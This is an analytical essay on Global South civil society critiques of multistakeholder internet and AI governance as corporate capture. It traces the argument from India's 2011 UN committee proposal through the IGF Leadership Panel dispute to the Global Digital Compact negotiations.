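# Global South civil society critiques of multistakeholder AI governance as corporate capture

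## Who the critics are and how the dispute over internet policy began

A group of civil society organisations, many of them from the Global South, argue that multistakeholder governance of artificial intelligence gives large technology companies power over the rules meant to bind them. Critics call this corporate capture, meaning that the companies a policy should regulate largely determine its content. The argument is older than the UN's work on AI. Its main terms come from a dispute over internet policy that began at a UN summit in the early 2000s and intensified in 2011, when India proposed a new UN committee.

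Multistakeholder governance means making or shaping policy in bodies where companies, governments, civil society and technical experts all take part, sometimes as equals. In multilateral governance, governments make rules together, usually through the UN or a treaty. The critics favour democratic multilateralism, in which governments decide after consulting the public and civil society, and companies have no share in the decision.

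### The groups and the people

IT for Change, a non-governmental organisation in Bangalore, India, has written much of the critique. Parminder Jeet Singh, its executive director during the internet dispute, wrote the texts on India's proposal discussed below. Anita Gurumurthy and Nandini Chami, also of IT for Change, extended the argument to AI. The groups' submissions to the UN on AI come from them and their colleagues or from the Just Net Coalition, not from Singh. But he raised AI in a UN submission in 2016, and in his later working paper *Breaking Up Big Tech* he argues for separating the data, cloud and "intelligence" layers of the largest firms. His World Economic Forum profile lists the governance of platforms, data and AI as his current work.

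The Just Net Coalition is a global network of civil society organisations. In an April 2014 statement to NETmundial, an international conference on internet governance in São Paulo, it said that existing arrangements suffered from "excessive corporate influence and regulatory capture". Singh later attached the statement to his UN submission, *Response to the Questionnaire of CSTD's Working Group on Enhanced Cooperation* (2016). The coalition made a similar complaint in a 2021 open letter against a proposed UN body.

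The Global Digital Justice Forum, for which IT for Change acts as secretariat, has the broadest membership of the three. Its members are development organisations, digital rights networks, trade unions, feminist groups, corporate watchdogs and communication rights campaigners. Its *Submission of Inputs for the Global Digital Compact*, written for the UN agreement that governments adopted in 2024, blames the "equal footing" multistakeholder model for entrenching corporate power. IT for Change and the Just Net Coalition both belong to the Forum, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence of broad support than it looks. But the Forum also includes large organisations with their own constituencies, such as Public Services International and Oxfam International. "Global South" describes the members' standpoint better than their location, since some, including the Transnational Institute, have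 their offices in Europe.

### Running the network and making policy about it

Non-governmental bodies do most of the technical coordination that the internet depends on. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a US non-profit, manages the system of names and addresses, including the root zone, which is the master file of endings such as .com and .in. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards that machines use to exchange data. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is an annual multistakeholder UN meeting where participants discuss internet policy but do not make decisions.

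Singh's case rests on separating this kind of work from public policy. In *India's proposal will help take the web out of U.S. control*, an article in The Hindu, Singh (2012) listed e-commerce, cross-border data flows, tax, privacy, and the responsibilities of search engines and social networks among the policy matters. His 2016 submission defined public policies as directions for action that legitimate political authorities lay out for a whole society, possibly with the force of the state behind them. Under that definition, only governments can make public policy, and companies have no claim to a share in it. His argument therefore depends heavily on the definition, which someone who thinks that ICANN already makes public policy will not accept.

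There is some reason to think that ICANN makes public policy. It admitted .xxx, a domain for pornography, over what Singh described as the objections of most governments. Editing the root zone is a technical act, but deciding that pornography should have its own domain is a policy decision. Pranesh Prakash (2012), of the Centre for Internet and Society in Bangalore, used the same case to show that a supposedly technical body had become entangled in policy. Singh could reply that such cases are why governments need a forum of their own, but they also show that ICANN's work includes both technical and policy decisions.

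### What governments agreed in 2005

The UN held the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Governments were divided over whether to create a central intergovernmental body for internet policy. According to *Unlocking Enhanced Cooperation*, by the Indian civil society group Internet Democracy Project, one camp wanted such a body, while the United States, Australia and Japan urged caution about any change, and much of civil society wanted processes open to everyone. The negotiators broke the stalemate at the last minute by calling for two processes.

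WSIS's *Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), usually known as the Tunis Agenda, called for an Internet Governance Forum (IGF) and a process of enhanced cooperation. The IGF has no oversight function and cannot bind anyone, though it may make recommendations "where appropriate". Enhanced cooperation was meant to let governments do their part in making international public policy for the internet "on an equal footing". It excluded day-to-day technical and operational matters that do not affect international public policy. Governments asked the UN Secretary-General to start the process by early 2006 but did not settle where it would take place or what form it would have.

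The critics read enhanced cooperation as policy-making by governments, and the wording gives them a strong case. The same agenda reserves "policy authority" over internet-related public policy to states as a sovereign right. Developing countries were not alone in this reading. The European Commission (2006) welcomed the outcome as recognition that governments should concentrate on the main questions of public policy and stay out of daily operations. But other paragraphs support the opposing side. WSIS also called for a multistakeholder approach "as far as possible, at all levels" and urged international organisations to let all stakeholders take part in "policy decision-making". The agenda makes governments responsible for policy but does not specify how much say they must give to others.

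"Equal footing" then acquired a second use. In the 2005 text it refers to governments' standing towards one another, which mattered because the United States was the only state that held a contract with ICANN. Later advocates applied it to all stakeholders. The Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a civil society network, wrote that all partners should work together on an equal footing in their respective roles. The UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD) gathered 69 replies to a questionnaire on enhanced cooperation, and its *Analysis of the Responses to the Questionnaire* (2014) shows the split between the two uses. India and Brazil kept to the older one and complained that governments had no global platform for meeting as equals. ICANN wanted any new process to admit all stakeholders on an equal footing. The Internet Governance Project, a research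 group in the United States, went furthest and denied that governments had any "special or unique role". IT for Change answered that treating all stakeholders as equals in policy-making "defies democratic logic".

Most of those who use the phrase in the second sense speak of "all stakeholders" rather than companies, but companies are stakeholders, and on the Internet Governance Project's view a corporation would have the same standing as a state. Sweden's foreign ministry made a smaller claim when it wrote of stakeholders engaging on an equal footing "in discussions". Singh accepted in 2016 that the IGF is an equal-footing body by design, because it exists for open deliberation. He objects to extending that equality to decision-making.

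The Internet Governance Project called the 2005 agenda's separation of the IGF from enhanced cooperation a "tremendous mistake" and wanted to abandon the agenda's definition of stakeholder roles. It did not claim that the text supported its position, so the more serious disagreement was over whether governments had been right in 2005. The Project argued that most internet policy issues are transnational, since the network consists of thousands of independently managed systems, most of them private, that operate with little regard for borders. APC took a middle position. It accepted governments as the main representative structure for international policy, but thought they could not account for interests that cross borders unless others participated fully.

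### India's proposal for a UN committee

Six years after Tunis, enhanced cooperation still had no institution. In *Where did the mysterious CIRP come from* (2012), Singh described how India came to propose one. At a UN meeting in New York in December 2010, IT for Change asked for a UN committee on internet policy, and India, Brazil and South Africa jointly called for a formal platform under the UN. In September 2011, officials and civil society participants from the three countries met in Rio de Janeiro. IT for Change, one of the organisers, presented a paper proposing a "UN Committee for Internet Related Policies". The officials then met on their own and drafted recommendations for a new UN body. According to Singh, the three countries had no time to prepare a joint proposal for the General Assembly that autumn, and India went ahead alone.

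Dushyant Singh, a member of India's parliament, presented the plan on 26 October 2011. As set out in *India's proposal for a United Nations Committee for Internet-Related Policies (CIRP)* (2011), the committee would consist of 50 member states, chosen for equitable geographical representation, and would meet in Geneva for two weeks a year. It would have seven tasks:

- develop international public policies on the internet;
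- coordinate and oversee the bodies responsible for the internet's technical operation, "including global standards setting";
- help states negotiate treaties and other agreements;
- address issues of development;
- promote human rights, including the right to development;
- arbitrate disputes where necessary;
- manage crises relating to the internet.

Four advisory groups, for civil society, the private sector, international organisations, and the technical and academic community, would meet back to back with the committee and send it recommendations. The IGF would also provide input. The committee would report and make recommendations to the General Assembly each year. The regular UN budget would fund it, along with a separate fund drawn from domain registration fees and meant mainly for a research wing.

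India presented all this as a blend of existing elements, common to the four institutional models that a UN working group had drawn up before the Tunis summit. Parminder Jeet Singh wrote, however, that only three of the models included a new intergovernmental policy body, while the fourth more or less kept the status quo and added the IGF.

In an article in The Hindu in May 2012, he defended the committee against two charges. The first was that India wanted to take over the technical system. He replied that India was largely comfortable with that system and objected only to American oversight of it. ICANN worked under contract to the US Department of Commerce and answered to US courts, and India wanted "exactly the same oversight" to pass to a body representing all countries. The second charge was that the committee was not multistakeholder. He replied that it would consult more widely than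 any other global body dealing with substantive policy. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, already made internet policy in much the same way, with governments deciding and others advising, and hardly anyone complained. He also presented the plan as an alternative to more authoritarian proposals from China and Russia.

The OECD comparison is the better of the two replies because it makes rich countries explain why a procedure they use among themselves becomes dangerous once poorer countries join. The reply on oversight does not fit the text. American oversight rested on a contract for managing names, addresses and the root zone, whereas India's second task extended to the bodies that set global standards, which would include the IETF. That task was also hard to reconcile with the paragraph of the Tunis Agenda that India was invoking, which excludes day-to-day technical matters.

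### Objections and retreat

The Internet Governance Project noticed the problem at once. It rejected the more alarmed accounts because the committee could only recommend, "recommendations are not laws", and the General Assembly would gain no new authority over the internet. But it noted that the speech claimed oversight of the technical bodies while the annex describing the committee left it out, and that the plan to draw on registration fees might mean a new tax, donations from ICANN or a takeover of it. The Project also observed that under India's proposal governments would develop policy and business and civil society would advise, the reverse of their roles at ICANN.

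Some opponents considered this inversion reason enough to object. ICANN told the CSTD that a mechanism in which governments call for input "and then make up their minds" is not multistakeholder at all. Singh used "multistakeholder" to mean consultation, while ICANN used it to mean a share in deciding the outcome.

Index on Censorship's *India changes its internet governance position* (2012) reported fears in Indian civil society that many of the 50 states would use the committee to control the internet for their own political ends. The comparison with the OECD does not adequately address this fear, because the OECD's members are mostly democracies and the UN's are not. Prakash thought the policy gap was real and a committee of some kind was possibly the best way to fill it, but worried because India had listed the committee's tasks without limiting its powers, and nothing obliged governments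 to heed the advice they received.

Index also reported that India had drawn up the plan without consulting civil society at home. It cited a Daily Mail claim that officials had consulted only one organisation, IT for Change, on the proposal taken to Rio. Singh replied that IT for Change had circulated its papers openly for years, to little response, and that Prakash and a representative of APC had also been in Rio. His reply answers the suggestion of secrecy, but it does not show that anyone consulted the Indian public, or even Indian civil society at large, before the speech in New York. Singh himself said the officials drafted the Rio recommendations in a session of their own, which was awkward for a proposal made in the name of democratising the internet.

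India backed away within a year. Sachin Pilot, the minister of state for telecommunications, indicated at a cyberspace conference in Budapest in October 2012 that the government was moving away from control of the internet "by government or inter-governmental bodies" and towards dialogue. He later told Index that India had decided to "nuance" its position.

### From ICANN to the technology companies

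The General Assembly never set up the committee. Two CSTD working groups, in 2013–14 and 2016–18, then tried to agree on what enhanced cooperation required, and both failed. Peter Major, who chaired the first group, blamed the search for consensus, because some participants insisted on unanimity, which gave each of them a veto. His explanation appears in Digital Watch's *Enhanced Cooperation in the Digital Age* (2025), an account of a session at the summit's twenty-year review.

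Meanwhile, the United States gave up its oversight of the root zone in 2016, which removed much of the original grievance. But ICANN remained under US jurisdiction, and that November eight Indian organisations, including IT for Change and Prakash's Centre for Internet and Society, jointly asked for a remedy. They specified that ICANN could become an international body without being placed under intergovernmental oversight.

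Singh drew the same conclusion a month later. In his 2016 submission, he recommended deleting the oversight task from India's plan and asked for a full UN agency on digital issues. The agency would leave daily technical work to the technical bodies and help states negotiate a framework convention. With ICANN largely no longer at issue, the argument centered on the role of companies. Singh wrote that a global digital corporation "certainly cannot have an equal role in policy making on par with governments".

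One of Singh's examples was AI. He argued that because there was no democratic international forum, the world had to look to the Partnership on AI, which the largest digital companies had just founded to study the technology and formulate best practices. He thought this was a job for democratic political institutions. But the Partnership had no power over public rules, so it was an example of companies filling a gap left by governments rather than capturing a public body.

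## The 2021 campaign against a UN multistakeholder body, and the argument behind it

In 2018, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, co-chaired by Melinda Gates and Alibaba co-founder Jack Ma. Paragraph 93(a) of his 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation described a "strategic and empowered" multistakeholder high-level body attached to the IGF. The body would address urgent issues, follow up on IGF discussions, and relay policy approaches and recommendations from the IGF to decision-making institutions. The UN later put the idea out for comment. The IGF's *93a Questionnaire Template* shows that the Roadmap listed it among several "ideas" that had "emerged" for making the IGF more relevant.

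The critics saw this as a way to bring policy-making into the IGF. They feared that the new body would replace enhanced cooperation, which still had no institution.

### The open letter

The Just Net Coalition, IT for Change and 14 other groups wrote to Guterres on 8 March 2021, a day before the public consultation closed. By 9 March more than 170 groups had endorsed the letter. The full text appears in ALAI's *Opposition to a Big Tech dominated body for global digital governance*, published by a Latin American news agency that was itself a signatory. The groups asked Guterres to:

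- shelve the proposed body;
- confine "digital cooperation" to policy dialogue and to helping UN agencies use technology, with no substantive policy role;
- open a formal consultation on a democratic system of global digital governance, "keeping vested corporate interests at bay".

The campaigners objected that the new body would make policy. They did not mind companies and governments sitting as equals on the IGF's existing Multistakeholder Advisory Group, because that group only plans the annual meeting. As evidence of the new body's policy role, they quoted the High-level Panel's report, which described a mechanism to "incubate policies and norms", look for regulatory gaps and send proposals to governments. They also took words such as "empowered" in the Roadmap as signs of a decision-making role. They predicted that, since no other UN body made digital policy, governments and companies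 would come to treat the new body's recommendations as global norms, whatever its formal powers.

That prediction is a stronger part of the case than the textual evidence, because it does not depend on what the drafters intended. Paragraph 93(a) does not repeat the language about incubating policies. In September 2020, a working group of the IGF's advisory group had drafted three versions of the body: a separate body of about 25 people, a small leadership team inside the advisory group, and a two-tier council. According to the working group's paper, *Some ideas on how to operationalize the MHLB* (2020), the body would take no decisions on the IGF's behalf and would mainly carry messages between the IGF and senior decision-makers.

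The signatories had less evidence on funding. They admitted in an annex that they could find no document setting out the fundraising plan. They relied on one sentence by the working group, which thought that some senior members would "probably" have a bigger incentive to fund the IGF's secretariat, "without making this a requirement at all". The signatories saw "more than a hint" of "pay to play" in this. That was an inference, because the working group expected people who already held seats to feel inclined to give money and did not propose that money should earn anyone a seat. The annex quotes the whole sentence, but the letter itself presents it as a suggestion of linking seats to funding, and IT for Change's *Over 170 Civil Society Groups Worldwide Oppose Plans* states as a fact that the body "is to be privately funded". Still, a member who pays for a secretariat can easily gain its attention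 without a written rule.

### What the UN set up

The consultation drew 84 contributions. The official summary, *Consultations on Paragraph 93(a) of the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation* (2021), reports that governments, civil society and the technical community were each divided over whether the body should exist. Only companies broadly agreed, and they wanted it inside the advisory group. Some contributors wanted the body to turn IGF discussions into policy recommendations, as the letter had warned. The summary attributes those suggestions to individual governments and civil society groups, and lists none from companies.

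Guterres went ahead, and on 8 November 2021 the IGF's secretariat invited nominations for a "Leadership Panel". Two weeks later, Parminder Jeet Singh and Milton Mueller, who signed for the Internet Governance Project, jointly asked him to reverse the decision. They were unlikely allies because the Project had criticised India's committee and rejected any special role for governments. But both men thought the panel would weaken the IGF, and they urged civil society and technical groups not to nominate anyone. Singh (2021), in *Seeking roll back of the IGF Leadership Panel*, wrote that an "overwhelming number" of responses had opposed this kind of structure. The official summary only partly supports this claim. The most popular option was a body within the advisory group, not the separate one the UN chose, but many contributors had wanted a new body of some sort. Evan Leibovitch (2021), replying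 on an ICANN mailing list, objected that the two men offered no alternative reform. Singh considered such demands a distraction from the decision at hand.

The panel's ten members took office in August 2022 (UN News, *UN chief appoints inaugural Internet Governance Forum Leadership Panel*, 2022). Governments, companies, the technical community and civil society have two seats each, and two more go to prominent individuals. Five others, including host-country representatives, sit ex officio. The IGF lists two members in the company seats: Hatem Dowidar, who runs the Emirati telecommunications group e&, and Maria Fernanda Garza, a Mexican chief executive who chaired the International Chamber of Commerce. Neither came from the large American or Chinese platforms. However, the panel's chair was Vint Cerf, co-designer of the internet's core protocols, who was then also a vice president at Google.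 Counting only the company seats therefore misses a link to the kind of company the critics had in mind.

The panel's mandate is narrower than the one the letter described. The IGF Leadership Panel's *Leadership Panel 2025 Report to the United Nations Secretary General* (2025) reproduces the terms of reference, under which members advise on the IGF, promote its work, help raise money for it, and pass messages between it and decision-makers. They have no power to make policy. The terms also bar any link between membership and financial contributions, which rules out "pay to play" as a formal arrangement.

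The prediction about private money was partly right. In 2025 the secretariat's trust fund received more than $500,000 from the private sector, about a sixth of the $3 million a year that the panel recommends. The panel wants industry and other stakeholders to give more, alongside money from the UN's regular budget. CircleID's *IGF Paper beyond permanence* (2026) still lists stable funding among the IGF's needs, even though the forum is now permanent.

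The panel has also moved somewhat towards policy. During the 2025 review of WSIS, the two diplomats leading the negotiations invited members of the panel and the advisory group to form an informal sounding board, whose topics included enhanced cooperation. The panel has no policy mandate, but this gave some of its members a hearing on who should make policy. They had access to the negotiators but no vote, which is roughly what the critics would allow companies under democratic multilateralism, except that the sounding board was open only to people already inside the IGF's structures.

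### The argument in general form

The critics' objection would apply to many bodies besides this one. Put as a series of premises, it runs:

1. People who must obey rules should be able to hold the makers of those rules to account.
2. Companies answer to their owners and not to the people whom the rules bind.
3. A company with an equal seat can block or dilute rules meant for companies.
4. Money, expertise and control of the agenda add to the influence that comes with the seat.
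5. In the absence of binding rules, voluntary standards fill the gap, and companies largely write those standards.

If all this is true, companies should have no share in public decisions.

Michael Gurstein, a scholar and activist, made an early version of the case in *The Multistakeholder Model and Neo-liberalism* (2014). He called the model "post-democratic", a term he attributed to some of its supporters. He argued that each participant in such a body pursues a particular stake and nobody has the job of representing the public interest. His main concern was tax and regulation, where Google and Amazon would become equal partners in decisions about their own profits. An essay in Bot Populi, an online magazine on digital justice, repeats the term. It objects that an interest in the subject replaces citizenship as the basis for taking part, and that talk of equal footing "hides the workings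 of power".

How much influence an equal seat gives depends on how a body makes decisions. Suppose a hypothetical 12-member body has three members each from governments, companies, civil society and the technical community. It is considering a rule that would require large AI developers to publish their safety test results, and all three company members oppose it.

| Who decides, and how | Votes needed to pass | What the companies need to stop the rule |
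|---|---|---|
| All 12 members, by consensus | 12 | One of their own members |
| All 12 members, by majority | 7 | Their own three votes and three others |
| The three governments, by majority, after consulting everyone | 2 | Two governments |
| The three governments, by consensus, after consulting everyone | 3 | One government |

Under consensus a single company has a veto, and the rule's supporters will be tempted to soften the text until that company accepts it. A majority vote removes the veto. Consultation also removes the companies' votes, but this does not necessarily weaken their position, since two governments may be easier to win over than three outsiders. In a committee of 50 states, the size India proposed, they would need 25. If governments insist on unanimity among themselves, as some participants did in the failed CSTD talks on enhanced cooperation, a company needs only one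 friendly state to block a text. The critics' case against equal seats is therefore strongest for bodies that work by consensus, and removing those seats achieves less if each government keeps a veto.

### Whether governments are more accountable

The most obvious reply to the critics is that many governments do not answer to their people either. This reply has force because the critics' own first premise would disqualify an autocracy as readily as a company. Even democracies do badly by that standard when they negotiate abroad. Hofmann (2020), in *The Multistakeholder Concept as Narrative*, notes that citizens have few institutional means of influencing international policy, and that multistakeholder bodies appeal partly because they promise to correct this. In *Multistakerholderism and Its Discontents*, the cybersecurity scholar Alexander Klimburg admits to "very real questions" about the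 approach's accountability and legitimacy, but argues that it has helped protect the internet from states, above all Russia and China, that want to bring it under government control.

The critics can answer that an unaccountable government does not make a company any more accountable. This supports denying companies seats, but the critics also need to show that governments should decide alone. The essay in Bot Populi makes that claim harder to defend, because it argues that international law has long served rich countries and transnational corporations.

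Mueller objects on different grounds. In a 2024 post for the Internet Governance Project, he argued that the internet's technical bodies succeeded because they took authority away from states, and that "multistakeholder" is a poor name for them because it hides this. ICANN gives stakeholder groups votes on its policy councils, while governments can advise but cannot sit on its board. He calls participation "meaningless" unless participants have real authority over decisions or can hold the decision-makers to account, for instance through independent review. He says he learned this from 20 years of offering advice to ICANN and the UN.

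If Mueller is right, governments can consult civil society and then do as they please, which is a serious problem for democratic multilateralism. But his alternative may not work outside technical coordination. Nandini Chami of IT for Change, in a 2025 interview with Bot Populi, pointed out that the technical bodies grew out of volunteer work and "opt-in mechanisms". She thought it unreasonable to settle human rights, security and data flows by the method used for managing the internet's "address book". A network operator can decline a technical standard, though doing so has drawbacks, but someone whose loan application an AI system has rejected cannot opt out of the rules on credit scoring. A body that is accountable to its own community, as Mueller says ICANN is, may still not be accountable to that person.

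### Presence and influence

The number of company seats is a poor measure of what companies obtain. The 2021 consultation allows a rough check, because we can compare what companies asked for with what Guterres created. Several companies wanted eight members, two from each stakeholder group, at "senior working level" and inside the advisory group. They got two members from each group, plus the two prominent individuals, but the panel sits outside the advisory group and its members are ministers and chief executives. Companies therefore lost on rank and location. Even the equal quotas are poor evidence of company influence, because other groups also wanted a balance of stakeholders. This is one case with low stakes, and companies might fight harder over a rule that cost them money.

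Hofmann reports that most empirical case studies of multistakeholder bodies find disappointing results. One survey she cites found that most partnerships for sustainable development failed to develop new global norms, improve compliance with existing ones, or substantially increase the participation of marginalised groups. This fits the critics' account of weak standards and missing rules, but a partnership can also fail without being captured, for example because its members lack money or disagree. Hofmann also describes these bodies as a response to gaps that governments had left, so the lack of binding rules may predate them.

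Chami argues that the gap exists because dialogue has become an end in itself. She said nobody ever explains how it is supposed to lead to rules. At the UN's high-level event for the 2025 WSIS review, which lasted several days, she counted only one session on enhanced cooperation. That is some evidence that the agenda was skewed, but it does not show who skewed it. The United States and other governments had their own reasons for avoiding the subject.

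Companies also get their way where they have no seat. Chami cited the tobacco treaty, where corporate interests entered the talks as "civil society or philanthropy". She also warned that trade agreements, which governments negotiate, are limiting developing countries' ability to tax and regulate digital companies. Mueller described how intellectual property interests bypassed ICANN's process and lobbied European politicians for a special deal on domain registration data. Even the essay in Bot Populi cites the OECD's 2019 AI principles, which governments adopted, as proof that powerful countries have "hijacked" standard-setting on AI. These cases suggest that taking companies out of the decision would end their formal veto but leave most of their lobbying intact.

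Defenders of the multistakeholder model can point to arrangements that exclude civil society as a reason to improve it. EFF, a US digital rights group, did so when it noted that Alibaba had dealt directly with Malaysia's government and the World Trade Organization (WTO). Defenders can also argue that rule-making needs companies' expertise. *Conceptual and normative approaches to AI governance for a global digital ecosystem*, by Stefan Germann and Amandeep Gill, later the UN's technology envoy, cites India, where civil society and technology pioneers brought about 90 drone manufacturers together with the aviation authorities to work out new rules. Such cooperation is useful, but it depends on companies sharing what they know, which they can do without a vote.

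Health policy offers a precedent for treating some stakeholders differently. *Constructing and contesting industry's role in multistakeholder governance*, a 2025 paper, analyses responses to World Health Organization consultations. Participation was the most common argument for a multistakeholder approach, appearing in 61.5% of responses, but respondents disagreed about who should participate. NGOs and academic organisations often explicitly excluded companies, while industry groups insisted on including them. One NGO called the alcohol industry the biggest obstacle to the policy under discussion. Critics of digital multistakeholderism want a similar distinction between stakeholders with a conflict of interest and everyone else, although "technology company" covers a far wider range of businesses than "alcohol producer".

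### Civil society's own seat

Many civil society groups wanted to keep the multistakeholder model because it had allowed them to take part. Two weeks after the Just Net Coalition's letter, 16 organisations, including APC and Access Now, sent the UN their own letter, *Consultations on the interpretation of paragraph 93(a) of the Roadmap* (2021). They supported the Roadmap's aim of strengthening the IGF, opposed any separate structure outside it, and wanted any new body to work as a peer of the advisory group. They too complained about the growing power of large technology companies, but expected a more inclusive multistakeholder process to help address it. At least nine of the 16 were based in Africa, Asia or Latin America, so Global South groups also disagreed among themselves. APC had already welcomed the suggestions in the working group's response as a basis for discussion. That response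 was part of the same exercise in which the Just Net Coalition found a hint of "pay to play".

In 2025, Chami answered that people confuse civil society's demand for access with a demand for equal footing for "all stakeholders", companies included. She wants civil society to be present and heard, and she rejects the secrecy of the WTO, where outsiders may not even know what text governments are negotiating. But she thinks civil society should stop asking for access in the name of all stakeholders. She is right that access doesn't logically require equal footing, since governments can publish drafts and hear civil society without giving anyone else a vote. In practice, though, governments would then control access as well as decisions, and a group they shut out could no longer appeal to a general principle that all stakeholders belong.

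IT for Change has itself appealed to that principle. In July 2026 it joined APC and more than 30 other organisations in signing ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), which objected that the UN telecommunications agency's new AI for Good Global Commission appeared to lack meaningful representation of civil society and academics. The signatories praised the multistakeholder model as a legacy of WSIS. They wanted civil society and academics inside the commission, helping to set priorities from the start, which they said "requires more than consultation".

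## The Global Digital Compact: what the groups asked for and what governments agreed

The Global Digital Compact (GDC) gave the critics a chance to contest the rules for digital technology as a whole, including AI. Governments negotiated it, with the UN ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia as co-facilitators, and adopted it in September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broader UN agreement. Companies and civil society could submit comments and speak at consultations, but they had no vote. The critics favour a procedure close to this one, so the Compact is also a test of what governments produce when they make the decisions themselves.

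### The demands of 2023

In its 2023 submission, the Global Digital Justice Forum asked governments to "unequivocally reject" the equal-footing model and set up a multilateral mechanism for public policy on the internet, platforms, data and AI. It wanted a "strong and central role" for civil society and social movements, but did not ask for one for companies.

Most of its demands on companies would have required legislation. Platforms would have to undergo human rights checks, and would lose legal protection for content posted by users if they failed to meet human rights obligations. Dominant platforms would have to share data. The largest digital firms would pay a Digital Development Tax, based partly on market share, into a fund for public digital infrastructure in developing countries.

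The Forum wanted communities to control and benefit from the data they generate, and each state to be free to set its own data rules. Its model was the Nagoya Protocol, an agreement on biodiversity that requires users of genetic resources to share the benefits with the countries that provided them.

The AI demands included:

- mandatory assessments of risks to human rights and security, both before and after the event;
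- binding common standards for the design, development and use of AI;
- binding rules on lethal autonomous weapons;
- rejection of trade rules that stop states from enforcing transparency, for example by barring them from demanding source code;
- access to national markets only for foreign AI providers that comply with rules on accountability and transparency.

Any state with a large enough market could adopt the last measure alone, but the others would be much less effective without an international agreement.

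The Global Digital Justice Forum also wanted limits on governments. It asked for a right to encryption and an independent agency to review state orders to remove content, and it opposed general scanning of private messages. Its *GDJF Statement to the Co-facilitators of the GDC Processes* paired binding rules for large technology companies with "checks and balances to contain state excesses". These demands partly answer the complaint that the critics trust governments too much, but the governments that most need such limits would have to agree to them.

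### A forum without defined roles

In a May 2023 policy brief on the Compact, Guterres proposed a Digital Cooperation Forum where states, companies and civil society would periodically review progress. Five staff members of IT for Change, including Gurumurthy and Chami, replied in Bot Populi. They agreed with much of his diagnosis but thought his remedies too weak. For instance, they said the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which he recommended, lacked the "teeth" to change how companies behave. They also argued that without international rules, practical guidance on AI would only prolong the status quo.

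Their main institutional objection was that the brief did not define the participants' rights and duties or say who would nominate them. Guterres had cited the International Labour Organization (ILO), which represents governments, employers and workers. IT for Change replied that the ILO has clear nomination rules and a body of agreed labour rights, while the new forum would have neither. It also asked whether the forum was meant to be the long-delayed mechanism for enhanced cooperation. Chami raised the lack of defined roles again at an IGF session in October 2023, according to an automated summary in Digital Watch's *A Global Compact for Digital Justice* (2023).

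The ILO is an awkward example for both sides. It shows that a body with several kinds of members can have precise rules, but its employers' delegates vote on binding conventions, a kind of power that companies would not have under democratic multilateralism.

Governments dropped the proposed forum before the first full draft of the Compact. In *Internet Governance and the Global Digital Compact* (2024), ICANN counted this as one of three signs that negotiators had heard the technical community. ICANN called the forum "multilateral", whereas IT for Change had seen it as a multistakeholder body that large companies could dominate. This disagreement between two experienced organisations supports Chami's complaint that nobody had defined the roles.

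### Objections to the drafts

The 2024 drafts met few of the economic demands. Commenting on the first revision in May, the Global Digital Justice Forum (2024) asked governments to recognize that countries may protect young digital industries, that technology transfer depends on flexible intellectual property rules, and that digital public infrastructure needs public money.

Merrin Muhammed Ashraf of IT for Change presented the Forum's response to the third revision on 22 August. The Forum rejected more soft law, meaning commitments nobody can enforce, and asked for binding rules. IT for Change's *Input at the Virtual Consultation on Rev. 3* (2024) summarises the five gaps the Forum found: development finance, the environment, data governance, the WSIS mandate and human rights.

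A longer commentary in Bot Populi on the fourth revision explained the objections to private finance and "interoperable" data governance. On finance, it cited a 2023 finding by the mobile industry association GSMA that only 5% of the world's population lived outside mobile broadband coverage, while 38% lived within it but did not use it. Building more networks would not help people who cannot afford to connect. But coverage had spread this far under a largely commercial model, so the figures are better evidence for subsidising users than for replacing private investment.

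The commentary's AI example was a translation model that Meta said gave state-of-the-art results in 200 languages, 54 of them African. Local organisations such as Ghana NLP and Lesan did better in several of those languages, but Meta's announcement drove investors away from local firms. If that account is right, private investment can reduce the number of developers even where the local product is better.

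The commentary described open databases of genetic sequences that anyone can use anonymously. A drug company can use a sequence from one of them and patent what it develops without the country of origin finding out, which undermines the Nagoya Protocol. Making databases more compatible would therefore spread the data faster without sharing the profits. This is a good argument against treating technical compatibility as a complete data policy. But open databases also help scientists in poor countries, and benefit-sharing rules could make the data harder for them to use.

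### The technologists' letter and the Forum's reply

On 1 July 2024, nearly 40 technologists, including World Wide Web inventor Tim Berners-Lee and Vint Cerf, published *An Open Letter to the United Nations* (2024). They warned that some proposals for the Compact "can be read to mandate more centralized governance". They feared a hierarchical model for technical matters and complained that bodies outside government had "only weak ways to participate" in the negotiations.

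The second revision of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), the latest draft at the time, gave them some grounds for concern. It endorsed "multilateral and multistakeholder approaches to Internet governance". Desiree, Julf and Achilleas (2024), co-chairs of a working group in the network operators' community RIPE, had alerted members to the new word "multilateral" three days before the letter. The draft also included plans for an AI dialogue among member states, with input from other stakeholders, and a new UN office for digital issues. But it gave the UN no authority over internet protocols or domain names and kept a central role for the IGF.

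The complaint about participation was also fair. In August, 19 organisations that run or support the domain name system, writing as the Technical Community Coalition for Multistakeholderism (2024), said they still could not tell how their comments had affected the drafts. They wanted all stakeholders to have an equal footing in policy decisions about the internet's "operational aspects". This claim is narrower than the one critics usually attack, and it leaves open who should decide on tax or AI liability.

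The Forum replied to the technologists on 15 August. It called their fear misplaced, noted that the draft was explicitly multistakeholder, and argued that they had overlooked differences in power between stakeholders. Bot Populi's *The Imperatives of Digital Governance Today* (2024), in which several members explained the reply, dismissed the letter as "needless alarmism". Richard Hill, of the Association for Proper Internet Governance, called it "absurd to pretend" that existing arrangements worked well while large companies were abusing their dominance. Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa was less enthusiastic about the Compact. She thought it paid too little attention to basic inequalities, but she valued it as a place to address them.

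The Forum was right about the draft it had. By then, negotiators had produced the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), dated 11 July, which stated that "Our cooperation will be multistakeholder". They had also removed "multilateral" from the paragraph on internet governance and named each stakeholder group. Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact* (2024) rated these changes as positive. The technologists, however, had been responding to the earlier draft.

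The Forum had the better argument on power. The technologists admitted that technical architecture alone cannot solve abuse, misinformation or inequality, yet they asked that "proposals for digital governance" in general follow the internet's multistakeholder practice. But the Forum had given technologists some reason to worry. In its 2023 submission, it asked governments to expand the International Telecommunication Regulations, a UN treaty, to include binding standards on interoperability and security. That could have moved some of the work of voluntary standards bodies to governments. The Compact contains no such plan.

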